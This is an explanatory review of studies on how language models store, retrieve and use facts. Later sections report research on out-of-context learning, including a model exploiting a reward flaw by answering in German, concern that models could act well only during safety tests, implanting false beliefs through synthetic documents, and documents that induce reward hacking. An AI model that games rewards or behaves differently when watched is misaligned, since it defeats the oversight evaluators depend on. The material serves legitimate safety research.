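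The smallest Gemma model completes 14.3 percent of the passages but passes all four questions for only 1 percent of the facts. It may have stored the other facts in a form it cannot retrieve, or the passages may have narrowed the choices enough for a good guess.

Another result seems to contradict the biography experiments. Calderon and colleagues compared success rates on the close and conversational wordings in 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference. If retrieval depended on matching the wording of the training text, the models should have succeeded more often on the close wording.

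But both wordings are questions, and they identify the subject in much the same way. The biography experiments also suggest that a model with enough practice in answering questions treats different forms of request alike. The encoded facts differ from the known ones in the presence of the passage, which supplies the competing keys that the question leaves out. The tests also compare overall rates, so they would miss cases in which each wording fails on different facts. Elazar and colleagues often found such cases in much weaker models.

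### Popular and rare facts

If varied wording makes facts extractable, models should have more trouble retrieving facts that few texts mention. Calderon and colleagues used visits to a Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often its facts appear in training data, and compared the least visited fifth of pages with the most visited fifth. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning are typical of the stronger models.

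| | Most visited pages | Least visited pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Known, among encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

The gap in recall was substantially larger than the gap in encoding for 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smaller Gemma models. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited storage capacity. Calderon and colleagues argue that the strongest models store most of these facts but have trouble retrieving them.

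The comparison in percentage points exaggerates the contrast between encoding and recall, because encoding is close to 100 percent and has little room to vary. Gemini 3 Pro fails to encode 0.5 percent of the popular facts and 5.5 percent of the rare ones, an elevenfold increase. It fails to recall 15.4 percent of the encoded popular facts and 36.7 percent of the encoded rare ones, a 2.4-fold increase. Rarity therefore harms storage too, although most of the model's errors on rare facts are still failures of recall.

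The result fits the biography experiments but does not confirm their explanation. Popular facts appear both more often and in more wordings, and page visits cannot separate the two effects. To test whether repetition without variation helps a large model as little as it helped the biography models, researchers would need access to the large model's training text.

### Reasoning before answering

In reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, a model writes intermediate text before it answers. Google and OpenAI trained the study's Gemini and GPT-5 models to do this. The researchers prompted the Gemma and GPT-4.1 models to reason step by step.

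Reasoning let the models trained for it recover 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. The strongest models could recall between 10 and 20 percent of all facts only by reasoning, which takes much more computation than answering directly.

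It is surprising that reasoning helps at all, because the questions require no steps of deduction. One possibility is that reasoning only makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. To test this, the researchers took the number k of correct responses out of n = 8 and estimated the probability that at least a share s would be correct in a new set of eight:

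P = Σ C(n, j) (k/n)ʲ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from ⌈sn⌉ to n

They then counted the questions for which P was above one half. More varied answers would raise this count when s is low, for example when one correct response in eight is enough, but not when nearly all eight have to be correct. Six of the models trained to reason improved at every value of s, which rules out variety as the main cause. In the three larger Gemma models, reasoning raised the count at low values of s and lowered it at high ones, as the variety explanation predicts.

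A model might also infer the answer from other facts. Reasoning recovered 5 to 20 percent of facts that a model did not encode, compared with 40 to 65 percent of encoded ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. The comparison supports this view, but some of the difference may reflect difficulty, because facts that a model cannot complete even when given the original passage are probably harder in other ways too.

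The researchers suggest that a model asked about the first concert of the band Oasis might first write what it recalls about the band's early years in Manchester, and that this text then helps it recall the answer. The biography experiments give a reason why this could work. A model trained on a fixed biography cannot retrieve Anya's employer from her name alone, but it could recite the biography from the beginning up to the sentence about her job. The recited text would restore the competing keys. On this account, reasoning compensates for the missing link between the name and the fact but does not create it.

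### Supplying the first token of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested how little help a model needs to produce an answer it has missed. They placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's response and let the model continue. They did this with 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters.

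The researchers chose the first token because predictions are least certain there. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the spread of the probabilities over next tokens was widest at the answer's first token and dropped sharply afterwards. The spread at the first token alone predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as the average spread over the whole answer.

They used three sets of English questions and left out those with one-token answers, since the cue would have been the entire answer. The cue corrected between 22 and 49 percent of each model's errors, and more than 40 percent for all but the three weakest models.

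| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors that the cue corrects | Right answers that the cue spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4,628 of 12,253 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

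A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average, so the cue helps only if it is correct. But a correct cue also gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris if told that its name starts with P. In the biography experiments, the same cue would give away nearly the whole answer, because the first token of a birth city rules out all but a few of the 200 possible cities.

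Some results suggest that the information in the cue matters. The gain was larger when the first token covered more characters of the answer. On a set of questions in seven languages, the gain was among the smallest in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. The models answered Russian questions fairly well without help, yet the cue still added little. In English, the gain was positive even for one-character cues.

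Sok and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by pairing questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two locations, and cueing each question with its own answer's first token and with its partner's. They focused on questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and on pairs where the model had given the two first tokens about equal probability. If the cue only supplied information, the model should continue both tokens with equal confidence.

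Four models changed their answers about as often after the wrong cue as after the right one. But they continued the right start more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, against 50 percent expected by chance. If the models recognized the right start in some cases and their preference was random in the rest, they would have recognized it in only 20 to 33 percent of cases. So the models do hold information about some answers they failed to produce, but for most of these questions the cue itself may explain the changed answer.

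As further evidence of stored knowledge, Sok and colleagues let the models reason through each question 16 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this corrected 77 percent of the errors that the cue also corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. The researchers inaccurately describe this as the criterion for encoded facts used by Calderon and colleagues, who measured encoding without reasoning and with the original passage. Requiring only one success in 16 attempts is also lenient, because a lucky guess can count.

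The cue cannot fix the problem, because it comes from the correct answer. To find the right start without it, the researchers had the Llama model try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two thirds of the questions, but the model usually scored its original start higher. So a model may be able to continue a correct answer but have no way to select it.

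### Rewriting documents before training

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, came closest to testing Allen-Zhu and Li's rewriting advice on an established model. They continued training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They then tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer without seeing the texts.

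Further training on the original texts made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a small and unusual collection may have damaged the model's general command of English, and that the texts expressed each piece of knowledge in too few ways.

They then compared two ways of rewriting. For simple paraphrase, a GPT-4 model rewrote each text many times using three prompts of differing difficulty. For their own method, EntiGraph, the same model first listed the people, places and concepts in a text. It then wrote passages about how two or three of them relate in that text, covering many combinations. The prompt always included the source text to make invented claims less likely.

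The researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the length of the original texts, because accuracy was clearly lower than with EntiGraph and rising more slowly. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, and accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text.

| Model | Texts available when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no further training | None | 39.5% |
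| Llama 3, trained on EntiGraph text | None | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| Llama 3, no further training | Passages found by a search system | 60.4% |
| Llama 3, trained on EntiGraph text | Passages found by a search system | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | The right document | 86.1% |

EntiGraph text alone gave 80 percent of the improvement that the search system did. Paraphrasing did poorly, which is harder to reconcile with the biography experiments, where five varied versions were enough. One difference is that paraphrases of a whole document probably keep its order, and rewording alone helped much less with the biographies than rewording and shuffling together. An EntiGraph passage puts the names of its subjects next to the claims about them, much like a biography with the full name in every sentence. The tests also differ, because many of the questions are about what an author thinks or why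 something happened, and a paraphrase may never state the answer directly.

Yang and colleagues explain the advantage of EntiGraph mathematically. They treat a document as a set of links between pairs of items and assume that a model knows exactly the links that its training text states. If the text links A to B and B to C, a new passage about A and C can add the link between them. After t new passages, the share of all pairs that the model knows is approximately

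A(t) = p + C [1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of pairs that the original text states, C depends on the share that can be deduced from it, and μ(k) is the share that the new passages cover at rate aₖ. The formula closely fits the measured curve. But it cannot explain why paraphrasing helps with the biographies, because it counts every stated link as known, and a paraphrase adds no links.

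There is little evidence comparing new wording with plain repetition in large models. *Hubble* made that comparison directly, with mixed results. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation by the lead researcher on EntiGraph, includes a comparison at the scale of pretraining. One set of models trained repeatedly on a limited collection of documents. Another set trained for the same total amount on that collection plus new documents that a model had learned to write from it.

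Training on the synthetic documents improved accuracy on questions more than repetition did. For comparison, Yang also trained models on 20 times as much unique text. The synthetic documents gave about 43 percent of the improvement from this extra text in a model with 3 billion parameters, and 58 percent in one with 6 billion. However, the synthetic documents are new texts on related topics, some with factual errors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of restating the same fact. The gain may come from added variety in general.

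*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) tested the effect of rewriting documents used in the continued training of Portuguese models, and scored the models on 44 tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, rewriting high-quality documents in various styles raised the benchmark's normalized score by 3.4 points over using the same documents unchanged. Rewriting low-quality documents raised it by only 0.5 points, and the pattern was weaker and less consistent in a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 0.5-point gain could easily be noise. The overall score is also a poor measure of whether a model can retrieve a particular fact, because the tasks range from school exams to judging the sentiment of social media posts.

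## From stating a learned fact to acting on it

A model that correctly gives Anya Briar Forger's birth date may still be unable to state whether she was born in an even month. It may also fail to use the date in a task where it matters. The table uses invented examples to separate four things a model can do with a fact.

| What the model does with the fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Stores it | Completes "Anya Briar Forger was born on" with October 2, 1996 |
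| States it on request | Answers "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" |
| Uses it in reasoning | Says whether she was born in an even month |
| Acts on it unprompted | Includes her birthday when asked to plan her first week of October |

The biography experiments compare storing a fact with stating it on request. Other experiments, some using the same biographies, test the last two abilities.

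### Parts of facts and pairs of facts

Allen-Zhu and Li studied what they call knowledge manipulation in a companion paper, first posted in September 2023 and later revised. In their first tests, the model still had to state facts, but in an unfamiliar form. As before, they fine-tuned the pretrained biography models on questions about some people and tested them on others.

A model that gave complete birth dates almost perfectly could still fail when asked only for the year. The biographies always put the year after the month and day, so the model had learned to produce "1996" after "October 2", not directly after the name. It retrieved the day of the month for only 82.3 percent of people.

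Order also mattered when a question asked for two attributes. A model trained on text that always gave the employer before the city of work did almost perfectly when it had to name the employer and then the city, but its accuracy fell drastically when it had to name the city first. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the model answered nearly perfectly in either order.

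### Classifying and comparing

The next tests require the model to use a fact in reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li chose the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies because it could state nearly every birth date and 98 percent of majors. Wrong answers were therefore unlikely to come from a failure to retrieve the fact.

Some questions were about a person's birth month. Others were about the person's major, and for these the researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score, from 0 for Computer Science to 99 for Music. Communications, Anya's major, scored 28. The models had to learn these scores from the fine-tuning questions. One group of models learned to give only the answer. Another group also saw examples that stated the relevant fact before the answer. When the question asked for the remainder after dividing Anya's score by 20, the answer in such an example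 was "Communications. 8."

The table gives accuracy on held-out people after fine-tuning on questions about 10,000 or 50,000 others. In the "fact first" columns, the model wrote out the month or major before answering.

| Question | Guessing | 10,000 people, answer only | 10,000 people, fact first | 50,000 people, answer only | 50,000 people, fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
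| Which of two birth months is later? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Luckiness of the major | 1.0% | 30.1% | 78.7% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckiness, remainder after division by 5 | 20.0% | 23.6% | 86.4% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two majors is luckier? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 88.8% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 21.6% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model needed training questions about tens of thousands of people before it could reliably tell whether a birth month was even or odd without first writing the month, although there are only twelve months to classify. On questions about majors, it did barely better than guessing even after training on 50,000 people, except when the question asked for the major's score, which is just another label for the major.

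Two possible remedies barely helped. Fine-tuning the model first on ordinary questions about birth dates and majors left its accuracy on the new questions almost unchanged. Training it on examples that state the fact before the answer didn't teach it to answer without stating the fact. After such training on 50,000 people, it picked the luckier major only 55.0 percent of the time when it had to answer directly.

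Allen-Zhu and Li then tried a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 5 million people with far more varied biographies. They claim that the model ranked majors barely better than guessing even after fine-tuning on 2.5 million people, but their results show 69.7 percent accuracy, compared with 50.5 percent for guessing. The claim holds for the difference in luckiness, where the model scored 78.9 percent when the majors were written out and 1.2 percent when they were not.

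The last test reversed the question, asking for a person's name given a set of attributes. Accuracy on held-out people was close to zero for every kind of training text that began with the name, even when the question listed all six attributes. The model succeeded only when the biographies put some attributes before the name. Writing out other facts first would not have helped, because the missing fact was the name itself.

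### Why writing the fact out helps

Writing the fact out splits one hard task into two easier ones. The model first states a fact, which it learned to do from the biographies, and then applies a rule to a word that is now in its input. Suppose the model writes the right month with probability h, always answers correctly when it does, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g. Its accuracy is then

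h + (1 − h)g

In the 10,000-person run on even months, h was 91.0 percent and g was 50 percent, which gives a predicted accuracy of 95.5 percent. The measured accuracy was 94.2 percent, so nearly all the remaining errors came from writing the wrong month.

After training on 10,000 people, the model wrote the right major 82.5 percent of the time but gave the right difference in luckiness only 21.6 percent of the time. It could retrieve the majors but had not yet learned to subtract their scores.

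Allen-Zhu and Li do not identify the mechanism in the model that makes a direct answer so much harder. One plausible reason is that the model has a limited number of layers. Geva and colleagues found that upper attention layers bring a fact to the end of the prompt, which leaves few layers to apply a rule to it. Once the model has written "October", the word is part of the input and passes through all the layers, so more of them can help apply the rule.

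This explanation is incomplete, because a last step that can turn 100 majors into 100 scores should also be able to sort them into five groups. Training may be a second reason, since a model can lower its loss on questions about 10,000 people by memorizing one answer per name, without using the stored major. An answer with five possible values also gives less information about the major than one with 100. This would explain why the model learned the scores much more easily than the remainders, and why questions about more people helped. Both reasons are inferences from the results, since the study did not examine the models' hidden states on these tasks.

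Larger models showed the same weakness when they had to answer immediately. Allen-Zhu and Li asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 which of two people was born earlier, choosing people whose birth dates an earlier model had given correctly. When GPT-4 could answer only yes or no, it was right 71.1 percent of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3 percent for people born between 1900 and 1910, where guessing gives 54.5 percent. In individual examples, it answered correctly when it wrote out the dates first. Many current models write intermediate text before they answer, so the weakness may not show up in ordinary use.

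### Combining stored facts with new ones

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can combine facts stored in its weights with facts in the prompt. They invented biographies with 39 kinds of relation, such as spouse and business partner. For example, a prompt names a company's new chief editor, and the question asks for the occupation of that editor's business partner, which the model can know only from training. The model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, wrote out its steps, so the experiment also tested reasoning with a stored fact.

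One experiment compared training directly on questions that require both stored facts and the prompt with training on two simpler kinds, one answerable from stored facts alone and the other from the prompt alone.

| Training questions | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
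| Two simpler kinds | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |

Writing out the steps was not enough when the chain contained a relation the model had never practiced. The researchers then trained on the combined questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model that had first learned the two simpler skills improved a lot, including on unpracticed relations, while the model trained directly on combined questions gained almost nothing. As in the celebrity experiment, practice with some facts made others usable.

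### Chatbots that models know only from descriptions

All these tests give the model an explicit question to answer. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would change its behavior because of a fact it had only read. They invented seven chatbots and described each in one sentence. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to a country's name with that country's international calling code, and Quokka always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on these descriptions, with no examples of the chatbots' replies.

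The test prompt included a chatbot's name and a question for it, but not the chatbot's task. To answer as Pangolin, the model had to retrieve the description and then write in German. The test therefore required the model to act on a fact, although the chatbot's name was a strong cue to retrieve it.

Training on 300 identical copies of each description gave at most 6 percent accuracy, averaged over the seven tasks. The model scored 2 percent before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in their automatic scoring. When they had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17 percent. With the training set kept the same size, paraphrasing a tenth of it was enough to raise accuracy above the untrained level.

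Another change was to add examples of three other chatbots doing their tasks. These did not raise accuracy above the untrained level when the descriptions were repeated, but they helped when the descriptions were paraphrased. The largest GPT-3 model then averaged 37 percent across tasks with one prompt. It always gave Quokka's fixed sentence, gave the opposite of an adjective 70 percent of the time and gave the calling code 60 percent of the time, but it never answered in German. Its accuracy ranged from 5 to 42 percent over seven prompts.

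The 6 percent score does not show whether the model trained on copies failed to retrieve the descriptions or retrieved them but failed to act on them. But Berglund and colleagues tested the two abilities separately and found that models could state a description more easily than follow it. With enough training data, even their smallest models could state a chatbot's task in response to new prompts. Larger models improved more at carrying out the task.

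A harder version left out the chatbot's name and referred to it by its maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin, and another described Pangolin's task. Models had to combine the two facts, and the best model scored 9 percent.

### Why the chatbot experiments concern a model's knowledge of itself

Berglund and colleagues wanted to predict when models might develop *situational awareness*, which they define as a model knowing how models like it are trained and tested, recognizing which stage it is in, and knowing that these facts apply to itself. The last condition matters because a model can know facts about a model without knowing that it is that model. The researchers give the example of Brad Pitt waking with amnesia and reading an article that says the actor Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until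 he realizes that the article may be about him.

Berglund and colleagues are concerned about safety testing. A model may have read papers and web pages in training that describe how developers test models. If it recognized a test and recalled the description, it could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The test would not contain the description, so the model would have to act on what it had read in training. Berglund and colleagues treat this ability as one component of situational awareness. They stress that even perfect scores on their chatbot tasks would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness, and their experiments do not test whether a model applies a description to itself.

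They also simulated a model that uses a description to exploit a flaw in its training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the paraphrased descriptions and on examples of chatbots at work, then trained it by reinforcement learning to write film reviews. The reward for a review y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where sentiment(y) lies between 0 and 1 and is_german(y) is 1 for a German answer and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the English prompt asked for German. After 500 updates, the model answered in German 88 percent of the time, and it eventually reached an average reward of 9.16. A second model, trained on the same data without the Pangolin descriptions, never discovered the German bonus and leveled off at 0.94.

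The result is strong evidence that a description can influence behavior that the text never demonstrates. However, this test was easier for the model than the earlier ones because reinforcement learning can amplify a rare behavior. The description only had to make German answers common enough for the reward to strengthen them.

### Facts implanted through tens of thousands of documents

Later researchers used more documents with more varied content. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a chosen claim as true, and researchers then train another model on them. The researchers choose false claims so that correct knowledge from earlier training cannot explain a model's success.

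Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts this way, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They tested several uses of a fact.

| Test | Example | What it measures |
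|---|---|---|
| Open question | What temperature suits a cake? | Stating the fact on request |
| Estimate | How much does a bakery spend on maintaining its equipment? | Using the fact in reasoning |
| Consequence | What safety rules does a commercial bakery need? | Using the fact in reasoning |
| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven | Acting on the fact unprompted |

After this training, the models usually relied on the false fact in all four kinds of test, except when the fact flatly contradicted basic knowledge, as an altered law of gravity would. Models that were instead told in the prompt to believe the fact also used it in estimates and practical tasks, but they often gave it up when another model argued against it, while models trained on the documents mostly kept to it.

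Slocum and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of a long description of each false fact. These models generalized less well than those trained on varied documents, and the researchers cite that variety as a key reason. Yang and colleagues' comparison of EntiGraph with paraphrasing also suggests that variety helps.

But the varied documents were written from descriptions that included possible consequences of the false fact as well as the fact itself. A document on bakery safety may therefore already have stated the answer to the "consequence" test, in which case the model only had to recall it. This objection applies less to the smart-oven task, because a request for code looks quite unlike an article or a textbook. The results also depend on another language model's judgment of the responses, and the researchers excluded those it found ambiguous.

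These results are consistent with the failures on birth months and majors, because a model estimating a bakery's budget can write down the oven temperature before using it, whereas the biography models had to answer immediately.

Models could also act on a fact in one situation and reject it in another. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. When the researchers trained the model without the ordinary web pages and without a marker at the start of each synthetic document, it brought up the implanted fact even in answers to unrelated questions.

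They also tested whether the models represent these facts like true ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts, then trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes still picked out most of the false facts, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. Picking out a false fact does not prove that the model rejects it, since the probe may detect traces of the synthetic documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

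### Many facts instead of many documents

Training a separate model for every fact takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model on thousands of false facts, with about 200 to 500 documents for each. Each document came after a prompt that stated its fact. They then put a new fact in the prompt and checked whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

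Because the fact is in the prompt, the model does not need to have stored it or to retrieve it. The test measures only whether the model uses the fact without mentioning its source. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did so in 9 percent of responses to simple questions before training, in 65 percent after training on 100 facts and in 86 percent after 10,000. Before training, when it accepted a fact in the prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Some of the gain therefore comes from the model no longer naming the prompt, rather than from using the fact more often.

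The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model did worse on false facts from public datasets. For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. On estimates and questions about consequences, the shared model came close to these models for most kinds of fact. On practical tasks, the shared model mentioned the prompt far more often than they did, and it gave up facts more easily when a user objected.

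The researchers asked each model whether various people, places and things, including some they had invented, were real or fictional. The heavier training on a single fact made models worse at telling real from fictional, while the shared model kept most of this ability.

### Documents about the model itself

Two later studies, like Berglund and colleagues' work, examine documents that describe the model being trained. In a preliminary experiment in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing the tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but training on them raised or lowered the rate at which models behaved this way.

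In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave. This training came after pretraining and before the fine-tuning that teaches the desired behavior. Two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had been trained on documents about different specifications. As in the Pangolin experiment, the documents affected what the models learned from later training.
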